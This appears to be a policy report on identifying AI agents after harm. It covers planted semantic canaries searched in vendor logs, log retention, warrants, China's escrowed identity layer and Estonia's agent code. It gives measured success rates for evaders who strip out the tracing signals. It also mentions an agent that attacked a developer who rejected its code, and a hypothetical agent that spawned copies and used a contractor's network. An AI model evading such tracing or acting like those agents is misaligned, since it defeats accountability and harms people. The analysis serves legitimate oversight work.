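An exact match shows only that a session contained the string. If the target of the flat scam pastes the chat into a chatbot and asks whether the landlord is genuine, that session will contain the officer's code too. A string on a public web page will match the session of every agent that reads the page. A website can avoid this by giving each visitor a different string, just as each session in the hacking tests had its own.

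### Combinations of ordinary features

Exact strings don't work against a deployer who alters incoming text before the vendor's model receives it. For these cases, Chocron and colleagues use features of meaning or style, which they call semantic canaries. Their list for conversations has 30 features, such as conceding a point and then reversing it, citing named authorities, and giving needlessly precise figures. Their list for web pages has 28, such as resembling a government notice, a hobbyist's site or a hotel listing.

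The officer picks several features at random, keeps the choice secret and has an AI model work them into the replies. After receiving the request, the vendor uses a classifier to estimate which of the chosen features appear in each session.

Many people concede a point before reversing it, so a single feature like this can't identify an agent. A combination of features is much rarer, and there are 142,506 ways to choose five from 30. The vendor reports a session if it finds at least $m$ of the $k$ planted features, rather than all of them, because the classifier will miss some and the deployer may have removed others.

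Suppose that each feature appears in a share $q$ of ordinary sessions, independently of the others. The chance that an unrelated session matches is then

$$\sum_{i=m}^{k}\binom{k}{i}q^i(1-q)^{k-i}.$$

With five planted features and $q = 0.2$, about 5.8% of unrelated sessions match if the vendor requires three features, 0.7% if it requires four and 0.03% if it requires all five. If the classifier finds each planted feature 90% of the time, the same formula with $q = 0.9$ gives a 99%, 92% and 59% chance, respectively, of recovering the right session. A higher $m$ flags fewer innocent accounts but misses more guilty ones. Features in real text are not independent (someone who cites authorities may also like precise figures), so the researchers measured the error rates instead of calculating them.

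### What the tests found

The researchers tested the method on three kinds of session: twelve-turn chats written by an AI model, web pages from Common Crawl (a public archive of the web), and hacking exercises in which an agent tried to break into 15 practice websites and find a hidden code. The table shows the results with five planted features.

| Session | Features required | Recovery without evasion | False-positive rate | Recovery after general rewording | Recovery against an informed evader |
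|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conversations | 3 of 5 | 96.4% | 1.5% | 83.1% | 19.2% |
| Web pages | 4 of 5 | 96.9% | 10.6% | 96.2% | 93.9% |
| Hacking exercises | 4 of 5 | 96.4% | 3.6% | 92.9% | 71.4% |

The informed evader knows the full list of possible features but not which five the authority chose. This knowledge hardly helps with web pages, because a page's headings, menus and text all show its purpose. It helps more in a short chat, where each feature appears in fewer places. This is a serious weakness, since scams and harassment usually happen in conversations.

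Planting more features helps, but recovery depends heavily on how many of them the vendor requires. In one test with nine features, the informed evader reduced recovery in conversations only from 100% to 84.7%. When the vendor required four of the nine, recovery against this evader fell to 47%.

The figures for conversations and web pages are based on large samples, with about 180,000 unmarked conversations and 200,000 unmarked pages. The hacking figures are much less certain. With five features, there were only 28 marked sessions, of which the search found 27 (96.4%), and the false-positive rate comes from 150 unmarked sessions. The researchers also chose the classifier's sensitivity for these exercises after seeing how different settings performed.

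Chocron and colleagues acknowledge that the marked web pages and hacking sessions were longer than the unmarked ones. This gave the classifier more text in which to find the features, which may have made recovery look better than it would be in practice. One AI model wrote all the conversations, and real customers' chats are probably more varied, so the false-positive rate at a real vendor could be quite different.

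### What evasion costs

The method relies on features that carry information the agent needs, so a deployer who removes them also damages the agent's work. The tests partly support this. In conversations with nine planted features, evasion made messages about twice as long and removed 28% of the names and 27% of the numbers. In the hacking exercises, it reduced the agent's success rate from 39% to 17% with six features, and from 31% to 9% with seven.

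With five features, however, the hacking agent succeeded in 25.0% of sessions with evasion and 21.4% without it, a difference of one session in 28. The tests therefore show no drop in the agent's success from evasion in the setting where recovery fell to 71.4%. Even without evasion, planting the features affected the agent's success rate, which was 46% on unmarked sites and ranged from 21% to 50% on marked ones. Small differences in success rate are therefore weak evidence.

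An evader determined to avoid every possible match had to give up much more. At stricter settings than those in the table, it lost 84.0% of ordinary conversations, 45.9% of ordinary web pages and 42.7% of ordinary hacking sessions. Losses this large would make a customer-service agent useless, but a scammer who can message a million people at almost no cost might accept them.

### From a match to a suspect

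Suppose that 1,000 other sessions were active when the false landlord read the officer's reply. At a false-positive rate of 1.5%, about 15 of them will match. The landlord's session will probably be on the list too, but only about 6% of the candidates will be right. In general, if the search recovers the right session with probability $s$ and wrongly matches a share $f$ of $N$ other sessions, the share of candidates that are right is roughly

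$$\frac{s}{s+Nf}.$$

A stricter setting for conversations uses nine planted features and requires the vendor to find six of them. Its false-positive rate is 0.20%. The expected number of false candidates falls to two, and about 28% of the candidates are correct. But recovery also falls to 79.0%, so about one search in five misses the agent.

The number of false candidates grows with the number of sessions searched. With 100,000 sessions in the window, even the stricter setting produces 200 false candidates. Sending the request to ten vendors adds false candidates at each, although the agent may have used only one.

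If the agent is still answering, the officer could repeat the search with newly chosen features. If the errors in the two searches are independent, only 0.4 of the 100,000 sessions would match both times on average, and the agent's session would have a 62% chance of matching both times. The improvement would probably be smaller in practice, because a long session with a varied style is more likely to match any combination of features.

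The search therefore produces a list of candidates to investigate. Chocron and colleagues recommend that the vendor's abuse team or a legal process review them before anyone acts, and that the threshold reflect the consequences of a mistake. A vendor might reasonably slow down three accounts for an hour on this evidence, but police should not arrest the account holders on it. The reviewers would also have to look at sessions of people who had nothing to do with the incidents, about 15,000 sessions a year if the vendor ran a thousand searches at the looser setting.

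Even the right account may not lead to the culprit, because an outsider may have hijacked the agent.

### What the vendors keep

The search works only while the vendor still has the text. By default, OpenAI keeps prompts and replies from its API, which other companies' software uses to call its models, for up to 30 days to check for abuse. Anthropic also normally deletes API data within 30 days, but it keeps content flagged as breaking its rules for up to two years, according to its *How long do you store my organization’s data?* A tracing request therefore usually has to arrive within a month of the agent's activity.

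Some business customers have contracts for zero data retention, under which the vendor doesn't store their prompts and replies. Anthropic still keeps the results of its automated safety checks under these contracts, but those wouldn't contain the officer's code.

Since June 2026, Anthropic has required data from its most capable models, the Fable and Mythos series, to be kept for at least 30 days. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* explains that some attacks become visible only when the company's systems compare many requests. The rule also applies to customers who use these models through Amazon, Google or Microsoft. On Amazon's Bedrock service and Google's agent platform, the cloud company holds the retained data, so searching it might require that company's help.

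Many businesses, especially in regulated industries, found this hard to accept. In August, OpenAI offered an alternative to Anthropic's policy, as reported in Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026). OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) describes a system in which automated checks look for misuse across many requests while the text stays in storage that the customer controls. When the checks find a problem, OpenAI learns only its type and severity, and its staff still can't read the text.

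Anthropic announced a similar system in September. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* says that alerts go straight to the customer, whose staff decide what to do. While Anthropic introduces the system, eligible customers can use the Fable models with zero retention, according to its *Covered Models*.

Under these arrangements, a vendor may have no text left to search when it receives a tracing request. Its automated checks might be able to look for a planted signal in the customer's storage, but the customer may be the deployer under investigation. Even if the vendor found a match, its staff may not be allowed to read the session to check whether the match was false.

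The gap probably matters less for scammers than for large companies, because a customer needs the vendor's approval to get such a contract. A large company whose agent has gone wrong usually has reason to cooperate once somebody contacts it. A criminal using a large company's stolen credentials is a worse case, and Anthropic reports that some of the misuse it has seen involved such credentials.

### Searches of other people's sessions

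Tracing through logs has a privacy advantage over registers and signed requests. Deployers don't have to register in advance, and their agents reveal no identity to the websites they visit. Nobody needs to learn whose agent it was unless something goes wrong. But the vendor has to keep logs linked to accounts, and every search covers the sessions of people who aren't under suspicion.

US police already make searches of this kind using reverse warrants, which require a company to find the people who fit a clue. EFF objects that these warrants make companies go through everyone's data to produce leads. The best-known type is the geofence warrant, used to find out whose phones were near a crime. Pfefferkorn (2026), in *Applying Federal Digital Communications Privacy Law to Hosted AI Models*, notes that after Google began complying with geofence warrants, they grew to more than a quarter of the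 US warrants it received. Google eventually changed how it stored location data so that it could no longer comply.

On 29 June 2026 the US Supreme Court decided a case about a warrant for location data from phones within 150 metres of a robbed credit union. NC Criminal Law's *Supreme Court Rules that a Geofence Warrant Is a Search* (2026) reports that the court held, six to three, that obtaining even two hours of location data is a search under the US Constitution. The court didn't decide whether the warrant was valid. The ruling may also affect other searches of whole databases, but it didn't concern AI prompts.

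Pfefferkorn argues that US law already requires a warrant for prompts and replies, and OpenAI says it requires one before giving their content to US police. OpenAI's policy also says a government request must "unambiguously identify the user account(s) at issue". Police who are tracing an agent don't yet know the account, so their request has to describe it by what the agent read. OpenAI evidently accepted such a description in the 2025 case, where the prompts and replies pointed to one account. A search that returns 15 candidate accounts would be much harder to fit under that requirement.

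The policy also conflicts with the protocol over secrecy. OpenAI normally notifies users before it gives their data to a government, unless notice would be illegal, dangerous or counterproductive. Chocron and colleagues assume that the vendor keeps the request secret from the deployer. The police might therefore need a court order for secrecy as well as a warrant.

A platform's abuse team cannot obtain a warrant, but it might not need one, because the vendor could search its own logs and suspend the account without telling the platform whose it was. This would protect the account holder's name, but it would also let a private company prompt the vendor to search strangers' sessions without a judge's approval.

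A government could abuse the method by placing a string on a web page about abortion or a protest and asking vendors whose agents had read it. The search would accurately identify people who had done nothing more than read the page. In 2025 Pfefferkorn asked whether OpenAI would fight warrants based on prompts about such subjects. Chocron and colleagues would require vendors to accept only authorised requests with a legitimate basis, limit their number and record them for audit. These safeguards depend on vendors and courts being willing to refuse a government. Allowing signals only in direct exchanges with a suspected agent would prevent most such abuse, but it would also stop investigators from leaving signals where an agent might find them.

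### Agents beyond the vendors' logs

A deployer who runs an open-weight model on its own machines leaves no vendor log, and Chocron and colleagues exclude this case. They do cover open-weight models that a company hosts for paying customers, because that company can keep logs by account. They argue that even malicious deployers tend to use vendors, which offer the most capable models without the expense of running them, and they cite attacks carried out through Claude. But Anthropic discovered the espionage campaign because it ran on Anthropic's service. Attacks that use self-hosted models are less likely to be discovered this way, so attackers probably depend on vendors less than the known cases suggest. Routine tracing would give criminals another reason to host their own models.

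The protocol also depends on an honest vendor. A deployer can choose one that keeps no logs or ignores requests, and such a vendor's response or silence doesn't show whether the agent was there. For some foreign requests, OpenAI's US company requires the police to use a treaty or another formal procedure between governments. This may take longer than the 30 days for which the logs exist. OpenAI will preserve data for 90 days on a valid government request, and for another 90 if asked, but the police can't say whose data to preserve until the logs have been searched.

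If a criminal is using a stolen account, the search leads to the account's owner. It still helps, because the vendor can cut off the agent and tell the owner about the break-in. The vendor's login records might help identify the criminal, but following them involves the usual difficulties of an investigation.

An agent that has already stopped can't read a newly planted signal, so investigators have to rely on something it read earlier. The agent that attacked Scott Shambaugh, for instance, had presumably read his message rejecting its code. Each vendor could have searched its logs from the hours after he posted the message for his exact words, though other people's agents that read the same public page might also have produced matches. The deployer was switching between several companies' models, but a match at any one company could have led to an account.

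## China's identity system for AI agents

China is setting up ways to register AI agents before an incident happens. A search of a vendor's logs starts only afterward, and it fails if the vendor never kept the text. National standards released in June 2026 give each agent its own code, mainly so that agents from different companies can work together. A separate state-run system, which its builders described in July, links an agent to a verified person but hides that person's name from the businesses the agent deals with. The identity is escrowed, meaning that only the state can recover the name.

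### The standards for agent codes

Cao (2026) reports in *AI agents get ‘digital ID cards’ under China’s first connectivity standard* that the State Administration for Market Regulation released the standards, GB/Z 185-2026, on 26 June. More than 70 companies worked on them under the guidance of the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT). Besides identity, the standards cover how agents describe their abilities, find each other and use outside tools.

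According to MIIT's *AI Enters the “Era of Collaboration”!* (2026), a registration provider verifies an agent, opens an account, assigns it a unique code, and issues credentials. The provider can later suspend, reactivate or revoke them. Two agents must check each other's identity before working together.

By 23 July more than 2,000 agents in key industries had codes, according to Yicai's *给“AI”发身份证！国内首个智能体互联标准体系发布* (2026). That is a small start compared with the tens of thousands of agents OpenAI launched in the one test that led to the Hugging Face intrusion. Yicai describes the standards as guidance, which suggests that companies do not have to follow them.

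Investigators can use a code to trace an action to an individual agent and, through the provider's account records, probably to whoever registered it. MIIT's explanation doesn't describe a way to hide the registrant's identity from the provider or any rule on who may look up the account. The state-run identity layer addresses both.

### Who built the identity layer, and whether it has launched

*Accountable yet Anonymous AI Agents* (He, Shan and colleagues, 2026) is an insiders' account of the identity layer. Yifan He founded and runs Red Date Technology, which helped to build the platform and owns part of the joint venture that operates it. His co-authors work for three official bodies: the State Information Center (SIC), which owns most of the venture; the China Internet Network Information Center (CNNIC), which gives agents their addresses; and the China Organization Data Service, which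 verifies companies. The paper discloses these interests and is unusually frank about the design's weaknesses. It also acknowledges that outsiders cannot reproduce the system, and nobody outside can check that it works as described.

They expected a public launch in the third quarter of 2026. No report of a launch had been found by early December, so it is unclear whether it happened.

Other Chinese projects, easily mistaken for the identity layer, did start that autumn. The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a research institute, began trials of its own agent identity network in Beijing and then, on 18 September, in Xiamen. Xinhuanet's *厦门智能体可信互联中心启动试运行* (2026) quotes a CAICT researcher who wants to know each agent's identity, whom it represents, what it can do and who is responsible if something goes wrong. By 9 October, outside companies and researchers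 could apply to join the network, according to Securities Times' *中国信通院智能体标识与身份网络面向社会开放接入*.

On the same day, IT168's *阿里云联合中国互联网络信息中心推出国内首个智能体可信基础设施平台* (2026) described a platform from CNNIC and Alibaba Cloud. The platform bases an agent's identity on internet domain names and certificates, and keeps a tamper-resistant log of registrations. CNNIC is also a partner in the identity layer, but IT168 mentions neither SIC nor the police ministry, so the platform seems to be another separate project.

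He et al. state that no law requires anyone to register an agent with their system. Other kinds of registration may be starting to become mandatory. Winzheng's *MIIT Notice No. 42* (2026) reports that devices with pre-installed agents must now carry an identity code to go online. This is weak evidence, because Winzheng is a little-known AI news site and no official text has been found to confirm the report. Even if the report is accurate, device makers might be able to comply without using the identity layer.

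### From a face scan to a traceable agent

Suppose Mei makes bags at home and has an agent that orders leather for her.

1. Verification. Mei opens SIC's app, which sends her to the identity service of the Ministry of Public Security, China's police ministry. The ministry checks who she is, partly by scanning her face. It then gives SIC a reference number and confirms that a real person is behind it. SIC issues Mei a digital identifier without learning her name. She does this only once.
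2. Linking. Mei installs SIC's connector, a small program through which her agent reaches the identity layer. The agent creates a private key, which never leaves it, and a public key, which Mei registers with SIC. SIC issues a credential linking that key to her identifier. CNNIC gives the agent a public address that looks like an email address.
3. Use. When the agent places an order, the connector produces a fresh proof that a verified person stands behind the agent. The leather supplier checks the proof, learns the agent's address but not Mei's name, and keeps a record.
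4. Tracing. If the supplier later reports a fraud, a legal authority can order SIC to hand over the reference number for that agent. It then orders the ministry to turn the number into a name.

The ministry gives each service a different reference number for Mei, so SIC cannot use its number to find her in another service's records. None of the credentials contain the number. The table shows how the design divides the information in ordinary use.

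| Organisation | What it holds | What it lacks |
|---|---|---|
| Leather supplier | The agent's address and a record of each verified call | Mei's name, her identifier and the reference number |
| CNNIC | The agent's address, public key and current location online | Any link to Mei |
| SIC | The reference number, Mei's identifier and all her agents | Her name |
| Ministry of Public Security | The reference number and her name | Any link to her agents |

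For a company's agent, the China Organization Data Service does the checking instead of the ministry. He et al. consider this case less sensitive because company records are largely public.

If Mei registers her agent, a court could trace it even if she runs an open-weight model on her own computer. A criminal with such a model would not register their agent.

The proof is weaker evidence that an AI was acting. It shows that somebody used the agent's key. Mei controls the computer that holds the key, so she might have placed the order herself. An agent may also start helper agents that share its key, in which case investigators cannot tell from a signature which agent acted.

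### Whether only attribution gives a legal remedy

He and colleagues argue that when an agent commits fraud, causes injury or breaks a contract, the victim has a legal remedy only if the act can be attributed to a person or an organisation. They find the alternatives insufficient. Even perfect monitoring of an anonymous agent doesn't identify anyone to sue. A bad reputation may warn future customers, but it doesn't compensate people already harmed. Preventive measures always miss some harms, and victims of those harms need a remedy. He and colleagues value all these measures, but think the law also needs a reliable way to trace an action to a specific person, available only through due process.

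To provide a remedy, a court needs a defendant it can order to pay, but that defendant does not have to be the agent's principal. If the marketplace where Tom lost $400 on a camera guarantees refunds in its terms, he can sue the marketplace, which he can already identify.

Other measures can protect people better than a lawsuit. If an agent overcharges 50,000 people by $8 each, hardly any will go to court, and a spending cap or a quick block would help them more. A regulator could sue on behalf of all of them, but it would need to know whom to sue. For a leak of medical records, prevention matters most because no payment makes the records private again.

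Attribution may also fail to produce a remedy. Let $t$ be the chance that a trace succeeds, $r$ the chance that it then reaches the person responsible, $q$ the chance that this person can pay, $L$ the loss and $C$ the cost of pursuing it. Going to court is worthwhile only if

$$t\,r\,q\,L > C.$$

With invented values of 90%, 70% and 50% for the three chances, Tom's $400 claim is worth $126 on average. If the case costs him more than that, he is better off dropping it.

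The value of $r$ matters because the named person may be a front. Suppose a fraudster pays a student to pass the face scan and link the fraudster's agents. The system then correctly leads the police to the student. As He and colleagues acknowledge, every real-name scheme has created a market in verified accounts, and they expect the same here. Their system makes fronts cheaper, because a student who passes the scan once can front for any number of agents. A trace to the student is still useful, since the student may know who paid, but the police have to find the fraudster by ordinary investigation.

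The victim can't start a trace alone, either. Tom would have to persuade the authorities to take up a $400 case, and if they refused, he would have no other way to learn the name. He et al. defend this restriction by arguing that any private route would also be open to businesses that only want to identify their customers.

Their design also weakens some alternatives. A personhood credential would let the marketplace ban the person behind the agent that cheated Tom. Under this design, the marketplace could ban only the agent, so the seller could link a new one and return under a new address.

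SIC can partly make up for this by revoking a person's credentials, which cuts off all their agents without revealing who they are. It is supposed to do so only when an authorised government agency formally asks. The paper does not settle which agencies count as authorised or how someone could appeal, which are serious omissions for anyone whose business depends on agents.

### Which actions leave a record

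To trace an order, investigators need evidence that Mei's agent placed it. The actions that leave such evidence make up what He and colleagues call the accountability surface. A system can record no actions, or it can record each session, each call to a service, or each message.

Suppose the agent connects to the leather supplier once, makes 40 calls to check prices and place orders, and exchanges 200 messages about delivery. A record of the session shows that the agent connected, but it takes records of each call to show that the agent placed a disputed order. If the dispute is about a promise made in the delivery messages, only signed messages will prove which agent made it.

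The Chinese system records each call, but only at services that demand proof, and services can accept agents without it. He and colleagues have yet to confirm whether agents will also sign individual messages. The supplier also checks the agent's credential at every call, so if SIC revokes it after the tenth call, the eleventh fails. A system that checked only at the start of a session would let all 40 calls through.

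More detailed records also reveal more about the user. Mei's agent has the same address at every service, so her leather supplier, bank and clinic could combine their records of it. The identity layer still wouldn't give them her name, but the appointments an agent books for a family can be enough to identify them. If each recorded call revealed an independent fact that was true of half the population, $n$ calls would narrow $N$ people to about $N/2^n$. For China's 1.4 billion people, 31 calls would usually be enough to single out one person, provided someone had a list matching those facts to names.

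Mei could protect herself by registering one agent for business and another for medical appointments. Services don't see the identifier that connects the two agents, so they could not link them from their credentials. SIC could, because both agents belong to the same reference number. The paper leaves open whether to give every agent a separate number, which would prevent this but make it harder to revoke or trace all of one person's agents.

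An agent can cause harm without making a verified call or signing a message. Such harm leaves no record at any of these settings, so investigators have to rely on ordinary evidence.

### Two agencies of one state

The main objection is that only rules and organisational boundaries keep the two halves apart. SIC and the ministry belong to the same state, and Chinese authorities can lawfully order both to hand over their records. No technical safeguard would stop an improper order. A court might use such orders to trace one fraudster, but an authority could also copy both tables and match them on the reference number, which would identify everyone who had ever registered an agent.

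Such abuse would be hard to notice. SIC and the ministry each log their own step, but nobody can currently combine the logs to see complete traces, because whoever did so would hold both halves of each trace. The system does not notify the person identified. The authorities could also start by tracing serious crime and gradually extend tracing to minor offences and routine surveillance.

He and colleagues raise a strong version of the objection to their own view, writing that on this reading the system amounts to "state legibility of the agent economy with privacy as its business-facing surface".

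In reply, they first argue that some lawful way to trace agents is unavoidable, because a system in which nobody could be traced would give wrongdoers immunity. They also point out that no major country allows fully anonymous finance at scale. They care about how the law and the system's design limit tracing. In their system, businesses have no names to leak or sell, and anyone who compromises only one agency gets a list of names or a list of agents, but not the link between them. A full trace needs two legal orders and leaves two paper trails. Registration is also voluntary.

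The argument about a single compromised agency is convincing. Suppose each agency has a 2% chance per year of losing its table to hackers, independently of the other. A single database with the same risk would have an 18% chance of exposing everyone within ten years. The chance that both agencies lose their tables in that time is

$$\left(1-0.98^{10}\right)^2 \approx 3.3\%.$$

The reference numbers stay the same, so a hacker could match tables stolen years apart. The true risk is probably higher than this because a capable hacker might attack both agencies at once.

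The argument that registration is voluntary is weaker. The authors recognise that pressure to register grows as more services demand proof. If banks and large shops all required it, Mei would have little choice but to register, whatever the law allowed. People whom the face scan fails to recognise could not register at all.

None of these replies answers the objection about a state that controls both agencies, as He and colleagues acknowledge. They suggest choosing a design according to whether the state or businesses pose the greater threat to the person. If businesses do, holding the name in escrow protects people from the organisations most likely to exploit it. If the state does, a digital wallet like the EU's is better because users decide what to reveal, although they can then choose to reveal nothing. In either case, He and colleagues think escrow is defensible "exactly where the tracing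 authority is credibly constrained, and nowhere else".

They do not judge whether China meets this condition, because they say that would take a legal analysis beyond their expertise. By their own test, however, somebody should have done that analysis before the system was built. They recommend an independent oversight body, regular reviews of the tracing powers and published statistics. They also hope to report how often tracing is used after the launch, and note that a count of zero could mean either that the system deters misuse or that few people use it.

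The same condition would limit tracing across borders. He and colleagues predict that countries with strong courts will refuse tracing requests from countries without them, and that the market for agents will split along those lines. A foreign shop cheated by a Chinese agent would depend on the Chinese authorities to find the agent's owner, because countries have no agreement on recognising agents' identities.

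### Cryptographic alternatives

Cryptographers have worked for decades on identities that only a chosen party can reveal. In identity escrow, which Kilian and Petrank described in 1998, Mei would encrypt her identity so that only a separate escrow agent could read it. She would give the supplier the encrypted identity and a zero-knowledge proof, like the ones used for personhood credentials, that the escrow agent could recover a genuine identity from it. This allows tracing without a central table that links Mei to her agents, but the escrow agent could read any encrypted identity it received, even without a good reason.

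Group signatures hide which member of a group signed something. A manager admits the members, each member gets a separate signing key, and one public key verifies all their signatures. The leather supplier would learn that some registered agent had placed the order, but not which one. In the standard design, the supplier couldn't tell whether two orders came from the same agent, so businesses couldn't combine their records as they can with the Chinese system's fixed addresses. But they also couldn't recognise a returning customer's agent by its signature. An official called the opener has a special key that reveals who made a signature.

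A dishonest opener could identify everybody. Threshold opening reduces this risk by splitting the opener's key among $n$ holders, so that any $k$ of them can open a signature together but fewer cannot. The usual method hides the key as a point on a curve. For $k = 2$ the curve is a straight line. Suppose the key is 7 and the line is

$$f(x) = 7 + 3x.$$

Three holders receive the values at $x = 1$, 2 and 3, which are 10, 13 and 16. Any two of them can draw the line and see that it crosses the vertical axis at 7. One holder alone learns nothing, because a line through a single point can cross the axis anywhere. Real systems use very large numbers and arithmetic that wraps around, and a larger $k$ requires a more complicated curve.

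The holders can use the key without reassembling it. Each computes part of the answer for one signature, and the parts combined identify its signer. Nobody ends up with the whole key, so identifying a million people requires $k$ holders to take part a million times. They could automate this, but they would still have to cooperate. In the Chinese system, an official with copies of both tables can identify people without further help from either agency.

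A suitable threshold can also make legitimate traces more reliable. Suppose each holder independently has a 10% chance of approving an improper request and a 95% chance of being available for a proper one. If two agencies must both agree, an improper request succeeds 1% of the time and a proper one 90% of the time. If any four of five holders must agree, the figures are about 0.05% and 98%.

Those figures depend on the holders being independent. He and colleagues object that the state would in practice appoint all five, and that the mathematics would not protect anyone if the state could order them all to cooperate. A country could give shares to courts, a data protection authority and a civil society group, but only if its government would let them refuse to cooperate. Holders would also need to replace lost keys and keep the system running across several institutions for years.

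The authors concede that threshold opening is better at preventing abuse, and they cite a 2006 scheme by Köpsell, Wendolsky and Federrath that combines it with group signatures to reveal a name only to law enforcement. They chose the weaker separation because the ministry's national identity service already worked that way, and a threshold scheme would have required rebuilding it. Even a perfect threshold scheme would not solve the problem of fronts, because the holders who opened the signature would still find only the student.

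## Estonia's agent code and the proposed US register

In November 2026 Estonia's government approved a bill that would let people register an AI agent that acts for them. US Senator Mark Warner has proposed a federal register of companies that sell trustworthy agents. Both plans go further than detection, which would need only a label showing that an agent is acting. Whether they need to go further depends on the purpose of each plan.

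### An ID for every session

The general idea appeared two years earlier in *IDs for AI Systems* (Chan, Kolt and colleagues, 2024), which proposed an ID for each running instance of an AI system, roughly one chat session. Three problems motivated the proposal: a user may be unable to check whether a system has a safety certificate, an investigator may not know whom to investigate after an incident, and nobody may know whom to call to shut down a malfunctioning agent.

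Each ID covers a single session because two sessions with the same model can behave very differently. A user may have given one of them harmful instructions, or an attacker may have hijacked only one. An ID for the whole model would cover millions of sessions, and an ID for a user account would combine everything that one customer's agents do.

Each ID would consist of a unique identifier and any facts that might help someone deal with the agent. These could include the company that runs the system, its test results, past incidents, the agent's instructions, and the other agents that it started or that started it. Suppose a user tells an agent to run an influence campaign, and it starts 500 helpers that each write to one voter. If every helper's ID listed the first agent, an investigator who caught one helper could find the others.

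An ID is useful only if people can't fake it. An attacker could alter an ID in transit, forge one from a trusted company, or attach a genuine ID to a different agent. Chan and colleagues think encrypted connections can prevent alteration and digital signatures can prevent forgery. To stop someone from reusing a genuine ID, the issuer has to bind it to what the agent produces, much as Content Credentials bind a statement of origin to a file.

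Chan and colleagues expect companies that run AI systems to issue the IDs, and expect the services that agents use to reward agents that have them. Their proposal doesn't call for a legal duty. A website might let an agent that shows an ID skip its puzzles, and a payment service might slow down agents without one. They recommend only limited experiments, starting where agents move money or contact real people. They think agents without IDs should still be able to use services.

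They suggest that an ID should perhaps identify the user only when the stakes are high, such as when a company's agent controls critical infrastructure. Even then, the issuer could let only government authorities read the name. But a data breach could make the IDs public, a government could obtain them through a legal investigation, and anyone who receives a name can pass it on. A shop would also like to know whether an agent's instructions contain a trick for disabling the model's safeguards, but those instructions may include the user's private details.

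A plain "this is an agent" flag would solve none of the three problems, but the certificate and the shutdown don't require the user's name. Someone who wants to stop a malfunctioning agent needs to know which company runs it and which session is at fault, so that the company can stop it.

### A human behind every action

*How to Count AIs* argues that the law needs more than this: at minimum, a "thin" identity that links each AI action to a human principal. In the article's hypothetical example, someone in 2030 taps "Yes" when Claude offers to speed up their home internet. Claude starts 17 copies of itself and consults AIs from other companies. Three months later the FBI arrives because some of these AIs have been using a defence contractor's network. By then some of the AIs no longer exist, and nobody claims the one that approved the connection.

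A flag would have been useless in this story because everyone already knows that AIs did it. A court has to identify who was in charge before it can decide whether that person is liable, and it may decide that nobody is. The article compares thin identity to the rules that require banks to identify their customers.

The article also argues for "thick" identity, the ability to distinguish agents as lasting actors with their own goals. It proposes a new kind of company, the A-corp, which AIs would run and identifiable people would own. Everything the company did would need a secure digital certificate, so a contract made without one would not bind the company. Because AIs need money and computing power for almost any goal, those running an A-corp would have a reason to keep out AIs that might waste its resources. The article predicts that each surviving A-corp would eventually behave like a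 single agent that the law could usefully fine.

That prediction is speculative because it depends on how future AIs respond to losing money. Thin identity doesn't depend on the prediction, since a register of owners would give a court somebody to question even if the AIs inside the company had nothing in common.

### Estonia's agent code

On 17 June 2026 Estonia's prime minister, Kristen Michal, announced that the country would give AI agents digital identities. According to the Estonian Government's *Estonia to become first country to create digital identities for AI agents*, he wanted people to be able to limit an agent's powers, for example to viewing data or to making payments up to a set amount. At present a person may have to let an agent use all of their rights and accounts.

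Luukas Ilves, formerly the Estonian government's chief information officer, explained in *Built for Delegation* (2026) that the plan would extend Estonia's existing arrangements for acting on someone else's behalf and would not make agents legal persons. He was objecting to some press reports that Estonia was granting rights to bots.

The bill came from Liina Vahtras, the minister for the economy and industry. Under the plan described in Daily Baltic's *Experts warn Estonia’s AI agent registration plan is dangerous* (2026), a person would register an extra code, the agent code, for an agent that acts for them. A shared register would link the code to the person, and authorities could look up whom an agent is acting for. The first plan covered companies as well as individuals and allowed each to register several agents. Vahtras narrowed it so that, to begin with, only individuals can register,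 with one agent each. The government will then assess how well the system works.

Other public bodies had 12 days to comment on the bill. In October, Delovye Vedomosti's *Министр экономики хочет ускорить принятие закона об ИИ-агентах, критики призывают к осторожности* (2026) reported that practitioners, state agencies and lawyers had criticized the bill, while the other ministries stayed silent. The State Chancellery was the only government body that had approved it by the deadline. Because the ministries had so little time, their silence is weak evidence that they opposed the bill.

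The longest published objection came from Cybernetica, an IT company that helped design Estonia's digital government. In 11 pages of comments, it called the bill incomplete, contradictory and badly prepared, warned that it could be dangerous, and advised ministries not to approve it as written. Arne Ansper, a development manager there, said that registering an agent would not make it secure. The agent would also need a way to prove its identity and sign documents as securely as people do with an Estonian ID card or the phone-based Mobile-ID and Smart-ID. If people gave broad powers to agents with weaker protection, the whole system would become less secure. The argument is sound, though Cybernetica has a commercial interest in it because Smart-ID uses its technology.

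Vahtras replied that the codes would help people distinguish themselves from machines acting in their name, and would not give agents their own identities. Her reply may reassure people who feared that Estonia was creating artificial citizens, but it doesn't answer Ansper's question of how anyone would know that the right agent was using the code. It also seems to conflict with the June announcement that agents would get identities of their own.

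The cabinet approved the bill on 12 November. *Estonia's Code for AI* (Teige, 2026) describes it as an amendment to the Public Information Act. Delovye Vedomosti reported that supporters called the plan a bold step and critics called it a PR stunt. The bill still needs parliament's approval, and no vote had been reported by early December.

### What the code adds to a flag

Äripäev's *Valitsus kiitis heaks kriitikat pälvinud AI-agentide agendikoodi loomise* (2026) reports that the government says the code should make clear whether a person or their agent is acting. It should also ensure that the agent's actions are secure, can be checked and are linked to a specific person.

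A flag would often be enough to make the distinction that Vahtras emphasises. If Mari's agent logs in to her bank, the bank needs only the label "agent", because it already knows whose account it is and the register would just repeat Mari's name.

Registration helps when an agent acts outside an account. If Mari's agent emails a small hotel to reserve five rooms and nobody arrives, a flag shows the hotel only that software made the booking. An authority could use the agent's code to find Mari, but the hotel would have to persuade it to look, and few authorities will investigate unused hotel bookings.

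A flag or a code does not secure an agent's actions. If the code is only a number, a fraudster who learns Mari's code can attach it to another agent, and anyone who looks it up in the register will find Mari. Signing each action with a secret key held by the agent would prevent this, although, as in the Chinese system, Mari could still use the key herself.

Michal's original aim of limited powers also requires a way to check permission. The bank has to know that Mari has allowed this agent to pay bills of up to €100. The Estonian Information System Authority's *Reason Reserve / Aruait* describes a separate state project to verify agents' authority and make their actions traceable. That project seems more likely than the code to deliver what Michal promised in June.

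Limiting each person to one agent makes the trial safer but less informative. Someone with separate agents for travel and tax could register only one of them. If they let both use the same code, an investigator couldn't tell which had acted. The trial will also provide little evidence about companies, whose agents may place far more orders than individuals' agents do.

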